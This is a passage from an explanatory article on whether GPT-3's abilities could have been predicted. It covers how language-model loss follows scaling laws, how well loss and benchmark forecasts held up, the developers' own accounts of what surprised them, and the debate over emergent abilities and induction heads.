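# GPT-3's unexpected performance and whether developers can predict what a language model will be able to do

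## How language models are trained, scored and forecast

GPT-3 is a language model, a computer program that produces text by predicting how a text continues. OpenAI, an American AI company, announced it in May 2020. It was about ten times larger than comparable earlier models, and it could translate, answer trivia questions and add three-digit numbers, although OpenAI had not specifically trained it for any of these tasks. People often say that it surprised its developers. The claim matters beyond GPT-3 because a developer has to commit the money for a large model before anyone can try it, and researchers disagree about how much the developer can know at that point.

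### Training and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("tokenizer" might become "token" and "izer"). The model uses the tokens so far to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The cat sat on the", a decent model gives "mat" a much higher probability than "seven". To write text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation.

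The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and slightly adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. Each was trained on 300 billion tokens, and the name GPT-3 usually refers to the largest.

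Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 1,400 times the figure for the smallest of the eight models.

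The loss measures how far off the model's predictions are. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 2.30 if it was one tenth, and 4.61 if it was one hundredth. Developers average this over a large sample of text that they kept out of training, and a lower average is better. Nobody expects a loss of zero, which would require the model to predict every token correctly and with certainty, because most sentences can continue in more than one way.

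### Benchmarks and few-shot prompting

People usually care less about the loss than about whether the model can do tasks such as translating or writing working code. They measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. The word is hard to guess without reading the whole passage. The score is the share of passages completed correctly.

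Scoring rules differ between benchmarks. On multiple-choice questions, Brown and colleagues took the listed answer that the model gave the highest probability as its choice. When the model had to write its own answer, they compared it with a reference answer, giving credit for partial overlap on some benchmarks and only for an exact match on others. Much of the later dispute about prediction concerns the choice of scoring rule.

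The score also depends on the prompt, the text the user gives the model to continue. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains some solved examples. Given "sea → mer, bread → pain, house →", a good enough model continues with "maison", the French for house, without any change to its parameters. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, which left room for 10 to 100 examples on a typical task. On LAMBADA, its accuracy was 76.2% with no examples and 86.4% with several examples laid out as fill-in-the-blank exercises. The same layout lowered the accuracy of the smallest of the eight models by almost 20%. A forecast of a LAMBADA score therefore means little unless it specifies the prompt.

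### From small models to large ones

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published their paper about four months before the company announced GPT-3. They trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along a power law: every tenfold increase in training compute, well spent, multiplied the loss by about 0.89. Their formula would carry the loss all the way down to zero, and they noted themselves that the curve has to flatten out before then. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, used a version with a floor. In the notation used from here on, it is

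L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. Henighan and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of the data, meaning the unpredictability of the text. The other term, aC^(−b), is the avoidable part of the loss. Its size at one unit of compute is a, and b determines how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the avoidable part by 10^(−b). Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, calculate that halving the avoidable part takes 2^(1/b) times the compute, which is a large increase because b is usually small.

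A made-up case shows how a developer uses the formula. Suppose that three small models, trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, reach losses of 3.50, 3.10 and 2.78. If the floor is 1.50, the avoidable parts are 2.00, 1.60 and 1.28. Each is 0.8 times the one before, so a is 2.00 and b is about 0.097. The developer now plans a model with 10,000 units. That is two more tenfold steps, the avoidable part should shrink to 1.28 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.82, and the forecast is a loss of 2.32. (Halving the avoidable part would take about 1,300 times the compute.)

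The weak point is that nobody told the developer the floor. It has to come out of the same fit as a and b, and a quite different floor can match the small runs nearly as well:

| Compute (units) | Loss if E = 1.50 and b = 0.097 | Loss if E = 1.00 and b = 0.074 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (small run) | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 10 (small run) | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| 100 (small run) | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.32 | 2.27 |
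| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.02 | 1.90 |

On the small runs the two curves differ by at most 0.01, which noise can easily hide. The gap grows to 0.05 at 10,000 units and 0.12 at a million. This is why the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) judges a scaling law by whether it predicts larger runs left out of the fit, at the scale where the developer has to make a decision. A close match to the runs used in the fit is much weaker evidence.

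*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) applies that test to a widely used formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). The formula keeps the floor but splits the avoidable part into two terms, one for the number of parameters and one for the number of training tokens. When Li and Maddison fitted it to all the runs in one set from the 2022 study, it described them well, including the largest. They then fitted it only to runs that used less compute, leaving a fiftyfold gap between those and the runs that used the most. The predictions got worse, and worsened further as the gap grew.

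Forecasts based on small runs also depend on how well the small models are tuned. Every run needs hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chooses beforehand, such as the learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the parameters), and small models are sensitive to them. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 they could see one but only imprecisely, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. A forecast may therefore fail only because the forecaster tuned the small models badly.

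### Four things to predict

A fall in loss from 2.78 to 2.32 means that the typical probability on the right token rises from about one in sixteen to one in ten. Nobody can tell from this whether the model will be able to add three-digit numbers, so it helps to separate four things a developer might try to predict before training: the loss, the average score over many benchmarks, the score on one named benchmark, and abilities that nobody has thought to test. Much of this division comes from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). They worked at Anthropic, a rival AI company, and several of them had helped to build GPT-3. They argue that the loss is predictable and average performance tends to follow it, but that performance on a specific task can change abruptly, and whole areas of competence can go unnoticed until somebody happens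 to write the right prompt.

A loss forecast succeeds if the developer states in advance the predicted loss, an error margin and the text to be used for the measurement, and the result falls within the margin. Forecasters usually state the error as a percentage. MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*, a report on a comparison of more than 1,000 fitted laws, describes the measure as the gap between the predicted and observed loss of a large model. The margin has to be tight, because in the made-up case above, a forecast of no improvement from a hundredfold increase in compute would have been only 20% off. A real forecast that meets the standard appears in Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page describing one of a series of research models. Marin registered its forecast for the largest model in the series in advance, worked from 300 times less compute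 than that model's training took, and came within 0.2% of the final loss. This percentage makes the forecast look slightly better than it was, because part of any loss is an unavoidable floor, and the same error is a larger percentage of the avoidable part.

To forecast an average over many benchmarks, the developer also has to fix the list of benchmarks, the prompts and the scoring rules in advance. Otherwise the developer could easily drop inconvenient benchmarks afterwards. It would be reasonable to require the forecast to be within two or three percentage points. But a developer can forecast the average correctly while being wrong about every benchmark. For example, if the developer expects 60% on each of two tests and the model scores 80% and 40%, the average is still 60%. Brown and colleagues plotted GPT-3's average over 42 benchmarks and cautioned readers against treating it as a rigorous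 measure.

When a developer forecasts a particular score on one named benchmark with a given prompt, errors on other tests can't offset an error on that one. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) used smaller runs to predict accuracy for models with up to 6.7 times more compute, and missed by less than three percentage points on average. The fit left out small runs that scored less than five points above random guessing, so the method depends on small models already being able to do a little of the task. The predictions were also tested on models that already existed, which is weaker evidence than a registered forecast because a researcher who has the results can keep adjusting the method until it works.

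Success is harder to define when forecasting abilities that nobody has thought to test, because once a developer names an ability and chooses a score for it, the forecast is about a specific benchmark. Ganguli and colleagues tried using language models as recommendation systems, a use that researchers had seldom studied in models of this type, and were surprised to find that larger models did better. No one had made a forecast that could be checked against this result. A developer can, however, commit to a limit, for instance that the new model will give no useful help with some class of dangerous task, and let outside testers try to refute it. The forecast stands until they succeed, but their failure to refute it never confirms it as clearly as the final loss can confirm a loss forecast when training ends.

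### When the forecast comes, and from whom

Predicting a model's final loss during training is easier than predicting it beforehand, because the early part of the training curve already reflects the data, the settings and any bugs. Kaplan and colleagues found that they could roughly predict the loss after a much longer run by extending the early part of the curve. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a researcher's page on a set of runs scored on mathematical text, applies this method systematically, fitting a curve to the first part of each run and measuring how far the projected end point is from the real one. Such predictions are useful for catching a run that is going wrong, but they come too late to inform the decision to start it.

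A forecast made after training begins is in substance a forecast made before training if it uses no results from the run. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI explains that it predicted the final loss of GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3, shortly after the run had begun, without looking at any partial results. Before training finished, it also registered predictions for all but the 15 hardest problems in HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, using information available before training started. OpenAI added that certain capabilities "remain hard to predict".

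Who makes the forecast also matters. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes prediction as a research field, lists the forecaster and the available inputs among the things that vary from case to case. In one of its examples, a company predicts the benchmark accuracy of its next model from the planned compute, tokens and parameters. A developer knows all of these and can train small models in the same way. Outsiders often know none of them; for example, OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, training compute and data make-up secret. Outsiders can still study finished models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto built scaling laws from about 100 publicly available models without training any themselves. But the claim about GPT-3 concerns what its developer expected, and outsiders' astonishment at a new model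 is poor evidence of that.

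## What OpenAI expected of GPT-3 and what it found

OpenAI's expectations for GPT-3 grew out of GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model it had announced in February 2019. Few-shot prompting already worked on GPT-2, though badly. Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's vice-president for research until December 2020, described one trial in *Improving AI* (2023), an interview with the investor Anjney Midha. The researchers gave GPT-2 five English sentences with their French translations, then a sixth sentence in English, and the model continued with a French version. Amodei recalls that the translation was terrible, almost worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. Unlike people who saw only a program that translated badly, he and his colleagues thought it remarkable that the model continued the pattern at all, and they expected larger models to do it better.

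GPT-2 also scored poorly on benchmarks. Brown and colleagues report that, with this kind of prompting, it correctly answered 4% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions benchmark. By the time they wrote, it was more than 35 points behind the best model on CoQA, which tests reading comprehension through a conversation about a passage.

### What the researchers expected

The main reason to expect improvement was the work on scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in January 2020. Its ten authors were all among the 31 people who wrote the GPT-3 paper, so it is good evidence of what some of GPT-3's builders believed a few months before the announcement. They believed that larger models would reach a lower loss, and would need less text to reach any given loss. But they wrote that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss led to better performance on language tasks,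 and they warned that smooth improvement in the loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared this to the way steady economic growth doesn't reveal the particular technologies behind it.

Brown and colleagues argued that a language model absorbs many skills in pretraining and stores them in its parameters. Earlier increases in size had improved performance on various tasks. The loss, which tends to correlate with performance on many of them, also falls smoothly as models grow. Brown and colleagues therefore thought it "plausible" that few-shot learning would improve just as strongly with size, and they trained GPT-3 to test this hypothesis.

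This is a weak forecast because it contains no numbers, so almost any clear improvement would have confirmed it. Brown and colleagues also published it together with the results, when it is easy to remember a guess as firmer than it was. Henighan and colleagues provide some independent support that the expectation came before the results. Their group of 19, 14 of whom also wrote the GPT-3 paper, wrote in October 2020 that scaling laws had partly motivated the work on GPT-3. Brown and colleagues also explain that training models of eight sizes let them test whether the smooth trend held for both the loss and language tasks.

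Not everyone in the field shared this expectation. Doubling model size had recently raised the record on LAMBADA by only 1.5%, and another group of researchers had concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues quote this conclusion and disagree with it, and their results on LAMBADA supported them. GPT-3 scored 8 points above the previous record with no examples in the prompt, and 18 points above it with several.

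### The loss

Kaplan and colleagues gave the loss of an efficiently trained model as

L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

This version of the scaling law has no floor, and C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations, so GPT-3's 3.15 × 10^23 operations come to about 3,650 petaflop/s-days. Dividing 3.1 × 10^8 by 3,650 gives about 85,000, and 85,000 to the power of 0.050 is 1.76. Anyone with the January paper could have calculated this forecast once OpenAI had settled on the number of parameters and training tokens.

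Brown and colleagues plotted the loss of their models against compute and found that the power law continued for two more orders of magnitude, with "only a slight (if any) departure". Henighan and colleagues later printed the formula for the line through those results:

L = (C / 3.47 × 10^8)^(−0.048)

At GPT-3's compute this gives a loss of 1.73. The January forecast is 0.03 higher, an error of a little under 2%. The 1.73 comes from a fitted line, so the largest model's measured loss may be slightly higher or lower.

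This error is about 7% of the improvement that the January formula predicted from the last hundredfold increase in compute. The formula gives a loss of 2.22 for a hundredth of GPT-3's compute and a loss 0.46 lower for the full amount. That drop would raise the typical probability on the right token from about one in nine to about one in six.

The choice of formula makes a bigger difference than this. The formula above counts the compute a run would need if the developer adjusted the parameters after every small batch of text. Larger batches save time but waste some compute. At the batch size that Kaplan and colleagues regarded as a reasonable compromise, a run uses twice the minimum. If only half of GPT-3's compute counts for this reason, the forecast rises to 1.83. Kaplan and colleagues also published a second curve, fitted to runs with a fixed batch size, which gives a much lower loss.

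| Formula | Loss at GPT-3's compute | Difference from 1.73 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, efficient training, all the compute counted | 1.76 | +2% |
| Kaplan and colleagues, efficient training, half the compute counted | 1.83 | +5% |
| Kaplan and colleagues, fixed batch size | 1.61 | −7% |
| Line through the GPT-3 results, as given by Henighan and colleagues | 1.73 | none |

Before GPT-3's results existed, Kaplan and colleagues had stated in a footnote that predictions should use the curve for efficient training. They had therefore already ruled out the worst of the three curves, which weakens the possible objection that one of them was bound to come close.

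The agreement between 1.76 and 1.73 is still partly luck, because the two numbers refer to different text. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI measured GPT-3's loss on text held out from its training mix, and WebText2 made up only 22% of that mix. Kaplan and colleagues had found that a change of text shifts the loss by a roughly constant amount and otherwise leaves the improvement much the same, so the rate at which the loss falls with compute is a fairer test than the loss itself. The two rates are very close. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.891 according to the January formula and by 0.895 according to the line through the GPT-3 results.

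The trend could also have ended before it reached GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their formulas contradicted each other at large scales. Efficient training uses only slightly more text as compute grows, and according to their formula for the effect of the amount of text, that lowers the loss only slowly. At some point the compute formula gives a lower loss than is possible under the text formula, so the laws have to break down there or earlier. They estimated that point at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of about 1.7, but cautioned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3 used a little over a third of that compute, so by its builders' own estimate the trend could already have broken down, but they found no clear bend in the curve.

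### Scores by model size

The average few-shot score over 42 benchmarks rose with model size, as the hypothesis implied. It rose faster than the average zero-shot score, for which the prompt contained no examples, so the larger models made better use of the examples.

Many individual tasks followed the same pattern. On TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, accuracy grew smoothly with model size and reached 71.2% for the largest model, slightly above the best system that could look up answers in a library of documents. Translation to and from English improved with size for all three languages that Brown and colleagues tested. They also asked about 80 people per model to tell the model's short news articles from human ones. People were right 76% of the time for the smallest model, 55% for the model with 13 billion parameters and 52% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing.

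The results for arithmetic were different. Brown and colleagues asked questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?", with 2,000 problems in each test, and counted only exact answers as correct. The table compares the two largest models, both given few-shot prompts.

| Test | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about half | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | about half | 98.9% |
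| Three-digit addition | under 10% | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | under 10% | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | under 10% | 29.2% |
| Two operations on three one-digit numbers | under 10% | 21.3% |

Memorization explains very little of GPT-3's accuracy at arithmetic. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems in their test and found 17 of them. For subtraction, they found 2. Many of the model's errors were also ones a person might make, such as failing to carry a one. Researchers later cited the jump in accuracy as evidence that nobody can predict specific abilities, and others replied that the jump came from scoring each answer as entirely right or wrong. The data can't show how sudden the improvement was, because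 the largest model is 13 times the size of the next one and OpenAI trained no models of intermediate size.

Henighan and colleagues recorded the probability that each model in the family gave to various answers to 6 times 4. The smallest models gave higher probability to small numbers close to those in the question. Somewhat larger ones began to give higher probability to multiples of 4 and of 6, and the largest gave 24 a high probability. The results were similar when they asked for the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest models gave almost no probability to either correct answer, larger ones mostly answered "George Washington" to both questions, and only the largest got both right. The loss on the correct answer fell smoothly throughout, but they thought the behaviour went through distinct "phases of learning".

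Even the largest model failed at some tasks. GPT-3 scored 49.4% on WiC, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing gives 50%. Brown and colleagues tried several ways of phrasing the question, and none worked well. All eight models also almost always failed to turn a reversed word such as "stcejbo" back into "objects". The largest succeeded less than 1% of the time, although it could remove stray symbols from inside a word about two-thirds of the time. One likely reason is that the model processes tokens, which are often longer than a letter, so it doesn't receive the spelling directly.

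ANLI falls in between. The model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All seven smaller models scored almost exactly at chance, about 33%. On the benchmark's third and last round, the largest model closed nearly half the gap between chance and the best recorded score. Brown and colleagues took this as a first sign of progress on a task that was still very hard for language models.

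### What its builders said about it

GPT-3's developers have made several statements about what surprised them, and these don't all agree. In the earliest, from October 2020, Henighan and colleagues wrote that they had not anticipated that the best model size for a given amount of compute would follow nearly the same rule for images, video and mathematics as for text. They mentioned GPT-3's few-shot learning not as a surprise but as a possible example of how abilities might lie on a spectrum that developers unlock gradually by increasing scale.

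In December 2020, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, gave the GPT-3 paper a best-paper award. In a press statement for the conference, Brown and colleagues wrote that they had set out to make a language model ten times larger than any before, and that "a new capability", few-shot learning, emerged from it. This makes few-shot learning sound like a by-product, which is hard to reconcile with their paper. The paper describes few-shot prompting of GPT-2 and presents improvement in this ability as the hypothesis under test. Perhaps by "new" they meant "newly useful". In the same statement they wrote that "we are probably approaching the limits of scaling". That forecast was poor, since OpenAI went on to build GPT-4 and to forecast its loss with the same kind of formula.

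The best-known testimony comes from *Robo-writers*, a March 2021 feature in *Nature*, which reports Amodei as saying that GPT-3 had startled OpenAI's team. "Startled" is the reporter's word; Amodei more carefully called the improvement over GPT-2 "unsurprising intellectually, but very, very surprising viscerally and emotionally". The team knew that GPT-3 would be better because it had more training data and more compute. But a person can correctly calculate that a model's loss will fall from 2.22 to 1.76 and still have no idea what reading its poems will be like. Amodei's remark is good evidence that the result moved him, but only weak evidence that any of OpenAI's predictions had failed.

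In 2023, Midha asked Amodei how GPT-3 had differed most dramatically from earlier efforts. Amodei answered that its ability to program in Python had really surprised him. The programs were very simple, and he acknowledged that the model could have memorized much of what it needed. But it could also write code for new situations that he thought appeared nowhere on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. OpenAI had not tried to teach it programming, and he estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of the text the company had collected from the web was Python. He says that the conventional wisdom at the time was that such models could not reason at all, and that the Python results convinced him that larger ones would reason well.

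This surprise differs from the one he described to *Nature* because it concerns a particular ability. The GPT-3 paper is consistent with his account, since none of the nine groups of tests in its results section covers programming. His account still calls for caution, because he was speaking three years after the event, as the head of Anthropic, a company whose plans depended on continued scaling, and was answering a question that invited a striking example. He may also remember the period as tidier than it was. He recalled that after GPT-2 he and his colleagues saw "no limit" to scaling, but the press statement for a paper he co-wrote predicted that the limit was near.

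### How outsiders read it, and how the claim hardened

Readers in 2020 disagreed about whether GPT-3 was surprising. The blogger nostalgebraist titled a post "GPT-3: a disappointing paper", and the benchmark results make that view understandable. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with few-shot prompts. BERT-Large, which was roughly 500 times smaller, scored 69.0 after additional training on the tasks, and the best model scored 89.0. The blogger also argued that GPT-3 was already close to the point where the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues had to break down, which would leave little room for further progress by the same method.

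Gwern Branwen, another pseudonymous blogger, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he began in 2020 and has revised since. He admits he was surprised. He had suspected from the results of other large models that the scaling curves were starting to bend, and he credits OpenAI with forecasting that they would not. Yet he calls GPT-3's ability to learn tasks from a prompt "unpredicted" and finds it more striking than the scores. He thinks a reader could not have predicted the jokes and stories he got from the model by looking at scores on benchmarks such as LAMBADA. He did not know how anyone could predict which abilities would appear at which scale.

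Branwen is right that the benchmarks missed a good deal, but "unpredicted" goes too far. Brown and colleagues had at least proposed that learning from the prompt would improve with size, but they had not predicted how much it would improve or on which tasks.

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, his 2022 follow-up, Branwen recalls that the consensus in May 2020 was disappointment at moderate gains from a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. But half a year later, people outside OpenAI had tried the model and been impressed by its writing, the paper had won its award, and researchers were explaining that they had seen it coming. Some people came to misremember GPT-3 as obvious, and others as a complete surprise. *Nature* found both attitudes in 2021. Sam Bowman, who builds tests for language models at New York University, called the few-shot results surprising and suspected that many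 people in the field felt the same. Yonatan Bisk of Carnegie Mellon University considered GPT-3 mostly a memorization engine, and said that nobody is surprised if a model that memorizes more can do more.

The strong version of the claim also dates from 2021. Stanford researchers, in a report on what they called foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks), described in-context learning, another name for few-shot learning, as something not "anticipated to arise". This is wrong about GPT-3. Its builders had seen few-shot learning in GPT-2, had measured how poor it was, and trained a larger model partly to find out whether it would improve. The wording is easier to defend if it refers to when the ability first appeared. Amodei says that GPT-2's French translations seemed "crazy to us", which suggests that the surprise about few-shot learning itself came in 2019.

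### How well each kind of prediction did

The loss forecast succeeded. Kaplan and colleagues had published the formula and said which version to use, and the trend continued with almost the same slope into a range where they knew it might break down. The forecast was not a proper registered one, because they did not state a predicted loss for GPT-3, an error margin or which text to measure the loss on.

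OpenAI's researchers correctly expected average performance to improve with scale, but Brown and colleagues predicted nothing more precise. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an outside analysis of the published scores, compares each benchmark score with the model's loss instead of its size. It does so because all eight models were trained on 300 billion tokens, which was inefficiently many for the small ones, so size alone is a poor guide to the performance a given amount of compute can achieve. On most benchmarks, the scores improved smoothly and at similar rates as the loss fell. A developer who had the loss forecast and the scores of the seven smaller models could probably have made a fair estimate of GPT-3's average. But this analysis came after the results, so it shows only that the scores followed a pattern regular enough to forecast from.

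Scores on individual benchmarks were much harder to predict. Some, such as TriviaQA, rose so steadily that extending the line would have worked reasonably well. On others, the smaller models' scores were not a useful guide to the largest model's. The model with 13 billion parameters scored under 10% on three-digit addition, scored at chance on ANLI and almost never succeeded at reversing words. From these results alone, OpenAI would have had little reason to expect the three scores to diverge. At 175 billion parameters, the addition score was 80%, the ANLI score had begun to rise and the word reversal score had not risen at all. The claim that GPT-3's abilities surprised its developers is most plausible for tasks like these, although Amodei's testimony does not mention any of them.

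Programming is the clearest example of an ability that nobody had thought to test, and nobody had forecast whether GPT-3 would have it. Kaplan and colleagues had written that a smooth loss curve might hide qualitative changes. They were correct, but their warning was too general for anyone to know from it to test GPT-3 on Python.

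## The view that particular abilities cannot be foretold

OpenAI forecast GPT-3's loss well but did not forecast its ability to write Python. Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that large models typically combine a predictable loss with unpredictable abilities, and that this causes problems. Being able to predict the loss encourages companies to pay for ever larger models, while the unpredictable abilities make it hard to foresee what will happen when a company releases one.

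People who hold this view compare particular abilities to the weather on single days, which is harder to predict than seasonal averages. The loss is an average over every kind of text, and any one task is a tiny part of it. Suppose that one token in a million in the test text is the answer to an addition problem, and that a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from one in a thousand to nearly one. The loss on those tokens falls by 6.9, but the overall loss falls by only 0.000007. The best forecast of GPT-3's loss was off by about 0.03, more than 4,000 times that amount. A forecast of the loss could therefore be very accurate without showing that the model would learn to add.

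Amodei made the same comparison in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. Patel asked whether anyone could predict the loss at which a given ability would appear. Amodei replied that this was much less predictable than the loss itself, which researchers can sometimes forecast to several significant figures. His examples were arithmetic and coding, from when he was working on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

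The comparison with weather shows that an average can be predictable even when its parts are not, but it doesn't show that the parts are unpredictable in principle. Meteorologists know why they can't forecast a particular day's weather months ahead, which is that small measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless. Nobody has shown anything similar for language models. Ganguli and colleagues write that it is not clear when or why abrupt changes happen, so their claim is best read as being about what developers can currently predict.

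Sam Bowman, the New York University researcher who had found GPT-3's few-shot results surprising, thought that many researchers at private laboratories shared the view that particular abilities cannot be predicted. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) compares a company that invests in a new, larger model to someone "buying a mystery box". The company can be confident of getting valuable new abilities, but it can't predict which ones, or what it will have to do to release the model responsibly. Bowman points to the 202 tasks in BIG-Bench, a test collection with many contributors. As models grow, scores rise gradually on some tasks and abruptly on others, and on the rest they stay level, fall or fluctuate.

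Bowman also cites a forecasting competition from the summer of 2021. Experienced forecasters, who had access to experts and a cash incentive, predicted the best scores that language models would reach on two tasks in each of the next four years. After one year, the scores were already well above the consensus forecast for 2024. This is weaker support for the view than it may seem, because the forecasters were outsiders, and forecasters can learn to correct an error that always goes in the same direction.

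### Abilities that appear abruptly

Ganguli and colleagues give three examples of sudden improvement with size. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, but accuracy jumped in larger versions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, guessing gives a score of 25%. Gopher models from Google's DeepMind scored under 30% when they had fewer than 6 billion parameters, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%. Google models that write short programs improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size, but when the number of parameters then doubled from 68 to 138 billion, the share of their programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13%.

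These examples are not equally convincing. The Gopher comparison is between models that differ more than 45-fold in size, so the improvement could have been gradual in between. The programming models don't have this problem, but a rise from 6% to 13% is much less dramatic than going from almost never adding correctly to usually doing so.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected many more cases and defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of scores against training compute, the score stays near chance until compute reaches some threshold, then climbs well above chance. They conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. This leaves open whether someone could have predicted it from another measurement of those models.

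Later writers have tended to emphasize the suddenness more. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes emergent abilities as appearing abruptly instead of improving gradually. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the 2022 definition but notes that researchers dispute how sudden the changes are.

The table gives some of the thresholds that Wei and colleagues listed. LaMDA and PaLM are both families of Google models.

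| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition with written working, after extra training | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Recognizing toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Mathematical word problems with written working | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
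| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

A developer can't use these thresholds to forecast what another model will do. On one arithmetic benchmark, GPT-3 models began to improve at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, but LaMDA models needed five times as much. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models were close to guessing, while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance despite being smaller and using less compute. Wei and colleagues say that a threshold is not a fixed property of an ability, and suggest that PaLM may have had better training data or a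 more suitable architecture. Nobody had tested each difference separately, because that would have cost too much.

Even well-informed people can misjudge what a model lacks. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on the WiC benchmark, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. They suggested trying a model of similar size that could use the words on both sides of a gap, whereas GPT-3 uses only the preceding words. PaLM later beat chance on WiC without that change, using about eight times GPT-3's compute.

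Wei and colleagues also found that, on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores had not. Amodei similarly told Patel that the probability a model gives to the right answer to a sum climbs from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model starts getting sums right. The objection that the jumps come from the scoring starts from these observations. But Wei and colleagues point out that the improving loss did not enable them to predict the model size at which the scores would rise sharply.

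### How an ability could form suddenly

Amodei suggested thinking of abilities as circuits "snapping into place" inside the network, although he said he did not understand the process. The best-studied circuit of this kind is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines how it forms. Amodei and other builders of GPT-3 contributed to this work, which was done at Anthropic.

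GPT-3 and most later language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. The layers contain attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. One kind, the induction head, works with an attention head in an earlier layer to continue patterns that have already occurred in the text. For example, if each word is treated as one token and a story that has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" reaches the word "Mrs" again, the two heads make the model more likely to predict "Dursley" next.

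The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position that holds "Dursley" also records that the previous token was "Mrs". In a later layer, the induction head starts from the new "Mrs" and searches the text for a position marked as following "Mrs". It finds "Dursley" and raises its probability as the next token. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data, so it is a simple way for the model to learn from its prompt.

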